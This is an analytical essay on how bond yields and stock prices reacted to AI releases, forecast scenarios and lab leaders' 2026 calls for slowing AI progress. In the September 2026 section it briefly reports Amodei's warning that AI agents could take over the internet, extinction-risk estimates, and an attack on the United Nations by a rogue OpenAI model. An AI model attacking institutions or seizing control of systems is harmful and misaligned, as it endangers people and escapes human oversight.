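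The evidence on inflation is less favourable. The gap between ordinary and inflation-protected yields, a measure of expected inflation, narrowed at every maturity around SLOWER releases but only at longer maturities around FASTER ones. If better public finances were lowering expected inflation, the effect should be bigger around FASTER releases. Corporate bonds don't support the argument either. If only government debt had become safer, credit spreads should have widened around FASTER releases, but they narrowed slightly, perhaps because companies became safer too.

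The fiscal argument also assumes that growth from AI would raise about as much tax as other growth. According to Fortune (2026), the Yale Budget Lab warns that it might not, because the US generally taxes capital more lightly than labour. Suppose the government taxes wages at 25% and profits at 15%. An economy with $60 in wages and $40 in profits yields $21 in revenue. If AI raises output from $100 to $105, but wages fall to $55 and profits rise to $50, revenue is $21.25. Output grows by 5%, but revenue grows by only 1.2%. The more AI's gains go to owners, as in Maresca's and Caballero's models, the less they help the government's creditors. Congress could also give the extra revenue away. Kung and colleagues point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

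### Companies that borrow to build

Good news about AI can also push yields up by encouraging investment. If a new model leads companies to expect higher earnings from data centres, they will want to build more and will compete for the money to do it. The Dallas Fed (2026) reports Wall Street estimates of about $300 billion in AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026. Long-term bonds carry more interest rate risk than short-term ones, and this borrowing could add as much of that risk as $360 billion of ten-year bonds, about an eighth of the risk from new Treasury debt.

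Analysts disagree about how much AI investment affects government bonds. Some cited in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) partly blamed it for the sell-off in May, when thirty-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007. A PIMCO commentary on Advisor Perspectives (2026) called the role of AI borrowing overstated and found its effect mainly in the spreads on the largest technology companies' own long-term bonds.

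Horwich reports that US private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018, even though annual capital spending by the five largest investors in AI data centres is likely to grow from $200 billion in 2024 to almost $1 trillion by 2027. Horwich attributes the steady share partly to a fall in homebuilding. This is only weak evidence against an effect on interest rates, because a surge in business borrowing can raise rates until homebuilders borrow less.

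Investment demand may help explain why yields were high in 2026, but it makes the falls around releases harder to explain. Andrews and Farboodi mention a possible exception from a 2007 paper by the economist Raj Chetty. When companies can't undo an investment, good news about the future may lead them to wait. A company that expects much better technology next year might postpone a data centre and keep the money in bonds. But companies are on course to spend almost $1 trillion a year, so they do not seem to be waiting.

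### Comparing the predictions

The table shows what each explanation predicts when an impressive AI model comes out. Only some of these predictions come directly from the economic models, and the rest follow from the models' logic.

| Explanation | Real yields | Corporate spreads | Cost of US default insurance | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower expected growth | Fall | Widen as profits weaken | Little change or a rise | Unclear |
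| Lower chance of an extreme outcome | Fall | Little change | Little change | Rise |
| Bond buyers miss out on the gains | Fall slightly | Widen if investors demand more for taking risk | Little change | Unclear |
| Wealthy winners save more | Short-term yields rise, long-term yields fall | Little change | Little change | Rise, perhaps temporarily |
| Better public finances | Fall | Widen | Falls | Rise |
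| Companies borrow to invest | Rise | Widen for heavy borrowers | Little change | Unclear |
| **Observed around FASTER releases** | Fell | Narrowed slightly, not significantly | No strong pattern | No clear change |

A lower chance of an extreme outcome matches the observations best, since a 2% rise in share prices would have been too small to detect. But this explanation also requires the strangest beliefs, and the different behaviour of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds shows that it can't be the only cause. Several of these effects could occur together. For example, heavy borrowing could raise yields over the year while unequal gains lowered them around releases.

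### Optimism and pessimism in the same yield

Suppose a research group publishes an AI scenario and long-term yields fall by 10 basis points, with no other news. In the simple theory with γ = 2, investors have lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.05 percentage points. In Kung and colleagues' model, they have raised it by about 0.014 points. In Maresca's 2026 model, they may now expect a boom that won't benefit most bond buyers. The fall in yields could therefore show that investors believed the scenario, but not whether they thought it was good or bad for growth.

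The same problem affects the level of yields. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish treated low real yields as evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth. That inference holds only if the people who set bond prices expect to share in the growth, and in Maresca's 2026 model they don't expect to.

None of these models explains why yields didn't rise around SLOWER releases. In Kung and colleagues' model, bondholders gain somewhat more from faster growth than they lose from an equal slowdown, because tax revenue grows faster than the economy. But the difference would be negligible for news as minor as one AI model's release.

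Andrews and Farboodi's suggestion that SLOWER releases were also good news, but less good than FASTER ones, could resolve this. The labels are based on a Metaculus question about when AI will pass a particular set of tests, but investors may care more about how capable it eventually becomes. The forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 fell around only one of the 13 SLOWER releases and rose around three. If yields respond in proportion to the average rise in that probability, they should fall about two-fifths as much around SLOWER releases as around FASTER ones. Ordinary Treasury yields did fall a little around SLOWER releases, but not by enough to rule out chance.

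Corporate bonds fit this suggestion less well. Credit spreads widened significantly around SLOWER releases, which would be surprising if lenders saw the releases as mildly good news.

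## Share prices after published scenarios and warnings

A long-term bond yield reflects expectations about the whole economy, so optimists and pessimists about AI can both explain the same fall. Share prices allow a finer test, because rapid AI progress should help companies that sell AI chips and hurt companies that AI might replace. Investors who believe a forecast of rapid progress will therefore treat the two groups differently. The overall level of the share market is less useful because it depends on real interest rates as well as profits, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish note in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*. But interest rates can't easily explain why software shares fall much further than others on the same day.

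Since the summer of 2025, journalists have attributed at least three falls in share prices to things people wrote or said about AI.

### August 2025: a report on returns and a remark about a bubble

On Tuesday 19 August 2025, Nvidia fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir nearly 10%. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, linked the falls to an MIT report claiming that 95% of companies investing in generative AI were seeing no returns, and to remarks late the previous week by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comparing the AI boom to the dotcom bubble. Asian shares followed, with SoftBank, a large investor in AI, losing more than 7% and the chipmaker TSMC 4.2%. Chinese companies largely escaped the falls, and the chipmaker SMIC rose 3%.

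The MIT report covered what companies had gained from AI so far, and it attributed the poor results to how companies had adopted the tools, not to the quality of the models. Altman was talking about share prices. Neither text was a published forecast of AI capability or danger, so an investor could have agreed with both and still expected general AI by 2030.

The timing also makes Altman's remark an unlikely cause, since a full trading day passed between the weekend and the fall. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, thought investors were worried that technology shares had risen too far, as many people had been arguing for weeks. Investors were also waiting for a speech by the chair of the Federal Reserve that Friday and for Nvidia's results the following week. The speech raised hopes of lower interest rates, and the Nasdaq was setting records again in September. The fall therefore looks more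 like a brief loss of confidence than a lasting change of opinion about what AI would earn, although it is hard to be sure because the prospect of lower rates could also have lifted shares.

### February 2026: a memo from the future

The Citrini essay is a much better test because it was a scenario about the future and came out when markets were closed. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published it on Sunday 22 February 2026 with Alap Shah, who manages an investment company. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026) describes a future in which the optimists are right about what AI can do, and this capability causes the crisis.

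*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the essay's scenario. Companies replace office workers with AI agents, spend the savings on more AI, and can then replace more workers. People who lose well-paid jobs spend less and fall behind on their mortgages. Software companies that private investors bought with borrowed money, such as Zendesk, default because their customers now use AI to build their own software. In the scenario, US unemployment is 10.2% by June 2028 and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%.

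Citrini and Shah also explained how particular businesses would lose money. Their best example, which Krugman quotes in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, is the food delivery company DoorDash. In their scenario, AI coding tools let a competent developer launch a rival app within weeks, and dozens do. The new apps pass on 90–95% of the delivery fee to drivers, who use software to watch for jobs from twenty or thirty apps at once. DoorDash's profit margin shrinks to almost nothing. Payment companies are hurt similarly when AI agents shop for people and avoid card fees.

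On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell 821 points. DoorDash fell 6.6% and the investment firm KKR fell 9%, according to Linas in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Kawa's *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario* listed 13 software companies whose shares were falling heavily, including ServiceNow, which the essay mentions. Mastercard, Visa, American Express, Synchrony and Capital One, which the essay had called vulnerable, were also falling.

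If the events in the essay would destroy 90% of DoorDash's value, and nothing else moved the share price, the 6.6% fall means that investors raised the chance of those events by about seven percentage points. That is a large revision to make over a weekend because of a text whose authors called it "a scenario, not a prediction", but it still leaves most investors thinking that DoorDash would probably survive.

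The best evidence that the essay affected share prices is the match between the companies it named and those that fell. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a journalist explaining a morning's losses will look for falling shares that fit the story. A proper test would compare the abnormal returns of every listed company in the essay, including any that rose, with those of similar companies that Citrini and Shah left out.

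### Tariffs, a falling sector and IBM

The Dow's fall coincided with other news. The Supreme Court had just ruled President Trump's tariffs illegal, Trump had responded with steep new ones, and the European Union had suspended consideration of its trade deal with the United States. Investors also feared an American attack on Iran. Krugman lists these events and says only that the essay "may have played a role" in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes the dip as perhaps the first caused partly by self-published fiction.

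Tariffs could explain much of a fall in an index. They are a worse explanation for a fall in the shares of software companies or of DoorDash, which delivers local meals and imports very little. It is less clear how well they explain a fall in card companies' shares, because tariffs that raise prices or slow the economy can reduce card spending.

Software shares were "already badly bloodied" before the essay appeared, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market*. After weeks of falling prices, another bad day is less surprising. The usual daily error in predicting those shares has also grown, so a fall that would stand out in a calm year may now be ordinary. Some of Monday's losses would probably have happened without the essay, but nobody can say how much.

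IBM fell about 13%, its worst day since 2000, after Anthropic announced that its AI tools could handle COBOL, a core part of IBM's older business. Reports of the essay's effect often include this fall, but the announcement threatened IBM much more directly than anything in Citrini and Shah's account of delivery apps and card fees. Although the essay may have made investors quicker to sell, most of the fall should be counted as a reaction to Anthropic's announcement.

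IBM also accounted for a good part of the Dow's 821-point fall, which newspapers attributed to the essay. IBM was one of the thirty companies in the index, which gives more weight to companies with a higher price per share. The rest of the fall reflected the unusual number of companies in the index affected by the essay, including Visa, American Express and Salesforce.

Share prices in the following weeks can't settle the question, because the war with Iran began before the end of February. Oil prices, inflation and interest rates then moved for reasons unrelated to AI, and any event window longer than a few days includes those moves.

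### The economists' replies

Economists mostly thought the scenario was wrong. Tyler Cowen said that very little of it rested on sound macroeconomics, and the economics blogger Noah Smith called it a scary bedtime story, The Irish Times reported.

The most detailed reply, which Lichtenberg summarises, came from Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. He cited job advertisements for software engineers, which were 11% higher than a year earlier, and surveys showing little change in how many people used generative AI at work each day. He also argued that AI's ability to improve itself does not mean companies will adopt it at the same accelerating pace, because new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. He added that replacing most office work would take vastly more computing power than companies now use, and that employers would keep human workers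 if demand pushed the price of computing above the cost of employing them.

Flight's more fundamental objection is that if AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, prices fall or profits rise, and somebody has more money to spend. Demand collapses only if wages collapse and the owners of capital hardly spend or invest their gains. Krugman makes the same argument, pointing out that streaming wiped out video rental shops without causing a recession. He allows one exception. If the people and companies who lose from AI are deep in debt, they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, but he sees no evidence that they are deep in debt.

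This exception matters most because the essay's crisis spreads through debt, specifically mortgages and loans to software companies. Those are the channels Krugman says a recession would need. The disagreement is therefore about how much the likely losers owe, which data on household and company borrowing could show. The current hiring figures that Flight relies on are weak evidence about 2028 either way.

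Others found a less drastic version of the scenario plausible. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in industrialising Britain when output per person grew but wages stagnated. A repeat would hurt workers for a long time without the financial collapse that Citrini and Shah imagined.

None of these replies shows that investors were wrong to sell DoorDash. Krugman thought the story about delivery apps might come true. New competitors can destroy a company's profits while the economy does well, and a buyer of DoorDash shares cares much more about the company's profits than about the economy. The macroeconomic objections apply to the fall in the index, which tariffs could also explain.

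Experts were less sure about valuations than about macroeconomics. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll on whether an AI productivity boom would reduce the share valuations of companies with a large percentage of white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Panelist Anil Kashyap said there were "just too many scenarios to quantify this".

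In his interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin drew the general lesson from the episode that markets look far ahead. Simple arithmetic supports him. If investors demand a 7% return and expect payouts to grow by 2% a year, about 91% of a share's price comes from payouts more than two years away. A believable threat to profits from 2028 onwards should therefore move the price at once. Short-sightedness is also a poor explanation for the lack of a visible reaction to forecasts like *AI 2027*, whose main events were no further off.

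### September 2026: the heads of the laboratories call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay saying that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026) lists his reasons as the risk of losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reports his warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the AI developer xAI, both said they agreed with Amodei.

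Before US markets opened on Monday, prices pointed to a 1.52% fall in the Nasdaq, according to *Market Bullets* (2026). The index partly recovered during the day and closed down 0.6%, while the S&P 500 closed down 0.5%. Nvidia fell 3.4% and the memory chip maker Micron fell 5.3%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. An index of semiconductor companies fell 5.9%, according to TheStreet Pro's *US Equity Markets Bend But Don’t Break*. The Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, fell 6%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

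More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Choe reported gains of 5.5% for the accounting software company Intuit, 7.8% for Autodesk and 5.3% for Adobe. All three had fallen earlier in the year because investors feared competition from AI. Communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79% while technology lost 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

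As in February, there was other bad news that day. An attack had shut down a major Saudi pipeline, and oil approached $110 a barrel. The ten-year Treasury yield briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. But this time the other news can't explain why chip shares fell so much more than the market. Even if they usually move twice as far as the market, the S&P 500's fall accounts for only about one percentage point of the chip index's 5.9% drop.

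SoftBank's 10.7% fall may also reflect Altman's statement over the weekend that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, which would delay a large payout for SoftBank and other early investors. Some of the falls had also begun before the essay. According to Tiarsmith's summary, Nvidia dropped 8% after the three men's statements, but that figure covers a whole week, and about five points of the drop came before the weekend.

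### Danger or less spending on chips

Fear of extinction should lower nearly all share prices. If a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the return investors demand from 7% to 8%, a $100 share whose payouts grow by 2% a year falls to about $83. The S&P 500 fell 0.48% that Monday. Even if fear of extinction caused the entire fall, the same calculation suggests investors raised their estimate of the yearly chance by only about 0.024 percentage points.

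Stronger warnings had come a few days earlier. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, saying the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the same company, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) describes the uproar that followed on social media. A 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year, the figure in the example. Yet the Nasdaq gained 0.96% in the last session before Amodei's essay.

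Investors seem to have feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who explained why a slowdown would hurt Nvidia far more than its customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres while AI is improving rapidly, but if progress slows, they can stop building and collect the income from what they already have.

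The same news can raise Alphabet's share price and lower a chipmaker's if it leads investors to expect less spending on data centres. In a made-up example, a cloud company has $150 billion left each year after its running costs and spends $100 billion of that on data centres, leaving $50 billion for shareholders. If it cuts construction to $80 billion, shareholders are left with $70 billion, or 40% more, while its suppliers lose a fifth of their sales to it. Amazon, which fell about 1.6% that morning, fit this pattern less well.

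Other analysts described the worry similarly. *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff* (Moadel, 2026) quotes Madison Rezaei of Bernstein, who wrote that nobody was yet calling for less spending or an end to training, but that investors had begun to ask what would happen if training slowed. No company had changed its plans, and Altman said on Monday that pacing did not mean stopping. Luria doubted that a real slowdown had begun, Deutsche Bank thought companies were unlikely to hold back while their rivals pushed ahead, and Trump dismissed the idea. If a real slowdown would halve the value of chip companies, an abnormal fall of 5% implies that investors raised the probability of one by ten percentage points. That seems about right for a proposal that powerful people supported but few expected to succeed.

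The gains in software shares support the same interpretation. These shares had fallen heavily in February, when a scenario of very fast AI adoption was published, and they rose in September, when a call for slower progress appeared. Investors apparently treated both texts as news about the pace of AI.

Investors may not have ignored danger altogether. The essay could have both raised and lowered their estimate of it, because a credible plan to slow down would make AI safer. Shares in cybersecurity companies also rose strongly, as one would expect if investors believed Amodei about cyberattacks and saw a business opportunity, although they may simply have risen with the rest of the software industry. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies with the most at stake, were still private, so they had no share prices to watch.

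AI shares were steadier on Tuesday, according to WGAU (*AI stocks hold steadier as Wall Street drifts lower*, 2026). The Dow lost another 328 points that day, but Dittman (*Dow Loses 328 Points While Waiting for the Fed*, 2026) blamed oil, bond yields and the coming interest rate decision. Two weeks later shares fell again on the Iran war and on what Dittman (*Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, 2026) called an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model. That incident involved an existing system, so even if it lowered share prices, it does not show that investors were still thinking about Amodei's forecast.

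### Warnings that left little trace

Less than seven weeks earlier, Amodei had signed a milder statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026 with the signatures of more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, if that ever becomes necessary. They were particularly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

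There is no good evidence that share prices reacted to the statement, and a reaction would have been hard to detect that day. A headline from 28 July, which Moadel links to, reported that Micron, SK Hynix and SanDisk were already down 30% and still falling. A slowdown would hurt these companies most, so a modest effect of the statement would not have been visible within their much larger decline.

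The July statement's wording probably explains the lack of a reaction better than its signatures do. It asked no company to slow down, so an investor could believe all of it without expecting Nvidia's chip sales to fall. In September, the people who decide how many chips to buy said that the pace should fall now. Amodei may also have been more convincing because he was arguing against his own commercial interest, with Anthropic due to list its shares that autumn.

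Extinction warnings have an even weaker record of moving share prices. On 30 May 2023, when the heads of the leading AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. Nvidia had just forecast very high sales of AI chips, and investors evidently cared more about those sales than about the warning.

The last months of 2026 were too turbulent for any single warning to stand out. In the first week of November, investors sold AI shares over fears of stricter regulation. The shares were already recovering by 10 November, when the AI Futures Project published its update predicting an intelligence explosion in 2027. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, rose 24.7% in a single day (Choe 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). Two weeks later, AI shares surged on a Monday and fell back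 on the Tuesday, while much of the rest of the market rose (Choe 2026, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*). When shares move that much on ordinary days, a forecast has to change expectations a great deal before anyone can see its effect. But Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so the next time Amodei warns about AI, researchers can see what investors think the warning means for his company.

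### Losers, dates and routes to profit

The table compares the texts by who stood to lose and how soon.

| Text | Likely losers | Date | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT report and bubble remark, August 2025 | Sellers of AI | Already happening | Nvidia fell 3.5%, Palantir nearly 10% |
| Citrini essay, February 2026 | Software, payment and delivery companies | By June 2028 | DoorDash fell 6.6%, many software shares fell |
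| Calls to slow down, September 2026 | Makers of chips and chip equipment | Immediately, if laboratories acted | Chip index fell 5.9%, some software shares rose |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | No particular company | 2027 | Tariffs hid any effect |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None yet | None | No clear effect |
| Hubinger's extinction estimate, September 2026 | Everyone | Within ten years | Nasdaq rose in the last session that week |
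| AI Futures Project update, November 2026 | No particular company | 2027 | AI shares were already recovering |

The texts associated with falls in share prices had a short chain of reasoning from their claim to a particular company's profits. Citrini and Shah explained how cheap coding would lead to rival apps and then to lower fees. In September investors had to work out the link themselves, but it took only one step, since laboratories that slow down need fewer chips. The AI Futures Project's forecasts were not associated with falls, though their dates are about as near as the Citrini essay's and their claims are far more dramatic. An investor who accepts that AI will automate AI research in 2027 still has to decide who will own the results, what governments will do, and whether money will matter.

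Investors had few facts to check such stories against. According to The Irish Times, Goldman Sachs found that 70% of S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI on their earnings calls, but only two had quantified its effect on their earnings. When companies don't provide numbers, a vivid account of how a company could lose its profits may be the most specific information available. That would explain how an essay with no new facts could move prices.

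Selective press coverage may explain part of the pattern. The press reports a forecast that lowers one share by 6% but overlooks one that lowers every share by 0.3%, although the second destroys far more wealth. The sample contains only seven texts, several published on days with a lot of other news, and it omits scenarios that named losers but that nobody read. It therefore can't show that naming losers causes a reaction. A fair comparison would require collecting every widely circulated AI scenario, recording in advance which companies each one threatens, and then checking those companies' share prices, whether or not a newspaper had reported a fall.

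## Share prices after new models and products

If investors ignore a published forecast until a product confirms it, share prices should move when the product is released rather than when the forecast is published. Price moves after new models and products are therefore the natural comparison for price moves after scenarios and warnings.

New products should usually move share prices more than forecasts do, even if investors take forecasts seriously. Suppose a share in a software company is worth $100 if AI can't replace the company's product and $60 if it can. Investors who think there is a 25% chance of replacement will pay $90. A forecast that raises their estimate to 35% lowers the price to $86, a fall of about 4%. If an AI company then launches a tool that clearly can replace the product, the price drops another 30%, to $60. The second fall is larger because investors were still very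 uncertain after the forecast. If the forecast had convinced them completely, the price would have fallen to $60 before the launch, and the launch wouldn't have moved it.

### Workers, usage and model releases

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) was the first study to sort companies by how much of their work generative AI could do. It tracked a portfolio that bought shares in the companies whose workforces were most exposed to the technology and bet against the least exposed. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the portfolio earned 0.44% a day, or about 4.5% in total, according to a March 2024 version of the paper. The revised abstract gives 5%. Evidence on hiring and profits after the release led Eisfeldt and colleagues to conclude that AI was replacing labour at the exposed companies, so investors may have been expecting lower wage bills. But ChatGPT's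 release was only one event, and any other news that favoured companies with many office workers would also have raised the portfolio's return.

A much larger study uses data on how much AI people actually buy. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, obtained records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records cover January 2024 to April 2026 and about 380 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. For each week, the study combines the growth in tokens, spending and active users into a single number, the AI factor. It then estimates this equation for each company from the previous 13 weeks:

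share return = alpha + (AI beta × AI factor) + (market beta × market return) + residual

A company has a high AI beta if its shares tended to beat the market in weeks when AI use grew unusually fast. Each week, the researchers sorted all US-listed companies into five groups of about 680 by AI beta and compared the next week's returns of the top and bottom groups. From March 2024 to March 2026, the top group beat the bottom group by 0.604 percentage points a week, which would compound to about 37% a year.

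They also measured this difference around 29 "frontier" releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and around 36 releases by other developers. The table shows the average return of the top group minus that of the bottom group, with t-statistics in parentheses. A t-statistic of about 2 is significant at the 5% level, and one of about 2.8 at the 1% level.

| Releases and adjustment | Day before to day after | Release day and next day | Release day to five days after |
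|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, unadjusted | 1.13% (2.59) | 0.70% (1.95) | 1.73% (3.31) |
| Frontier, market model | 1.09% (2.21) | 0.68% (1.78) | 1.23% (2.12) |
| Frontier, five factors and momentum | 0.61% (1.62) | 0.45% (1.53) | 0.93% (1.80) |
| Other, unadjusted | 0.46% (1.49) | 0.38% (1.58) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Other, five factors and momentum | 0.28% (1.19) | 0.15% (0.86) | 0.25% (0.72) |

The five factors are known patterns in share returns, such as differences between small and large companies. Momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, matters here because high-beta companies had already done better over the previous year.

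High-beta shares clearly rose more than low-beta ones after frontier releases, but it is less clear that the releases caused the difference. High-beta shares also did better by 0.34 percentage points a week when there was no frontier release, so a gap of about 0.4 points would be normal over the longest window. With the fullest adjustment, the remaining gap is 0.93%, which is significant only at the 10% level. Adjusting for the five factors without momentum leaves 0.75%, which isn't significant even at that level.

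Roughly half of the gap opened before release day. Measured from five days before a release, it reached about 3.5% by about five days after. In Andrews and Farboodi's study, bond yields also started moving before releases. Leaks or investors buying ahead of expected announcements could explain some of this.

The S&P 500 company with the highest average beta is AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, and retail is the most exposed industry. The chipmaker AMD has one of the most negative betas, so a high beta should not be taken to mean that a company is an AI company. Each estimate uses only 13 weekly observations, so some companies will be in the top group by chance. The results show that the market distinguishes between companies when a new model comes out, but they are a poor guide to which businesses investors expect AI to help.

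If investors had fully believed forecasts of steady progress, an ordinary new model should not favour any group of shares. Borri and colleagues suggest that investors may have been revising their views of which companies AI would help. They also accept that investors may instead demand a higher return for owning high-beta shares because those shares are riskier. More than half of the weekly gap remains when they leave out weeks with frontier releases, so repeated surprises at new models can't explain all of it.

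### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese model releases, eighteen months apart, allow a comparison of how quickly investors reacted. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between the market closes on Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Taboga measures the reaction between the closes on 15 and 17 July.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
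|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |

Chipmakers' shares fell the most in January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Customers paid $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek also put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were about $79 million. If good AI needed so little computing power, companies might buy far fewer chips. Shares in Amazon and Meta, which buy many chips, held steady or rose.

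Kimi K3 was also close to the best models of its time, but it was not especially cheap. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times as much as on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Taboga therefore interprets the release as news of another strong competitor. That would hurt Zhipu and MiniMax, which depend on selling models, more than Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) linked the falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices on 17 July to news from Moonshot.

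The explanation is convincing for July, but the contrast with January 2025 partly reflects which companies were listed at the time. Zhipu and MiniMax were not, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt their share prices as badly.

The speed of the July reaction is also less certain than the dates suggest, because chip shares were already falling. According to Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026), a fund that tracks thirty chip companies had lost 20% since its record high on 22 June. On Thursday 16 July, semiconductor shares in the S&P 500 fell 4.3%, which CommBank's *Wall Street falls as chip weakness offsets solid earnings* (2026) described as part of a run of large daily swings. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) says Kimi K3 was unveiled on Friday. If that is right, the new model can't have caused Thursday's fall unless word had leaked.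 Thursday's fall probably made up most of the two-day drop in chip shares.

Zhipu's shares are better evidence of a fast reaction. They fell 28.5% on the Friday alone, which implies a fall of about 9% on the Thursday. Even if the Thursday fall had another cause, a one-day drop of 28.5% is very unusual, and it came just after Zhipu's model lost its lead among open models.

The moves in US shares had other explanations. OPB's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026) reports that South Korea's main share index rose 6.2% on one day that week and fell 6.4% and 8.9% on two others. At the end of July, Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) attributed weakness in chip shares to Chinese competition and to worries about spending after Alphabet reported investing $5.8 billion more in a quarter than its operations brought in.

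Investors reacted faster to Kimi K3 in July 2026 than they had to DeepSeek in January 2025. In 2025 they waited for adoption figures and outside analyses of an unfamiliar company's model. In 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world the day after its release, and investors had a precedent for what a strong Chinese model might do to share prices. The faster reaction could be due to this better information or to better judgement learned from DeepSeek, and two episodes are too few to separate the two explanations.

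After R1, demand for computing power kept growing, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Anyone who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected cheap models to reduce chip sales was wrong, at least for the next eighteen months. Investors may also have learned from this, which could explain the smaller fall in July 2026. A simpler possible explanation is that Kimi K3 needed plenty of expensive computing.

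The DeepSeek episode also suggests that prices don't always respond to information as soon as it is public. DeepSeek had published the most alarming number, the $5.6 million figure, in a technical report on 27 December 2024, a month before Nvidia's fall. R1 did add new evidence that a model built on that cheap base could match the best reasoning systems. Still, investors who took a month to react to a published fact might take much longer to react to a forecast.

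### Claude Cowork and companies that maintain old software

In early February 2026, software shares fell after Anthropic released new tools for Claude Cowork, its AI assistant for office work. Investors were selling shares in companies whose products AI might replace, whereas the shares that rose after ChatGPT's release in 2022 belonged to companies whose workers it might replace. Some companies are in both positions. A software developer, for example, can save on programmers while its customers use AI to write their own programs.

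It is hard to tell how much of the fall the Cowork tools caused, because Anthropic also released a major new model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February. Price changes measured over more than a few days would reflect both releases. Investors may also have reacted to the combination, first seeing a use for AI that threatened software companies and then seeing the AI improve.

Gong studied three other dates on which investors learned or read about what AI agents could do. The sample has 31 companies: eight that maintain and modernise old computer systems for customers, 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems, and seven large software and infrastructure companies for comparison. The table shows average abnormal returns from the day before each date to the day after.

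| Date | Event | Maintenance companies | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2026 | Anthropic webinar on AI coding for service companies | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February 2026 | Reaction to Anthropic's COBOL announcement | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March 2026 | Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

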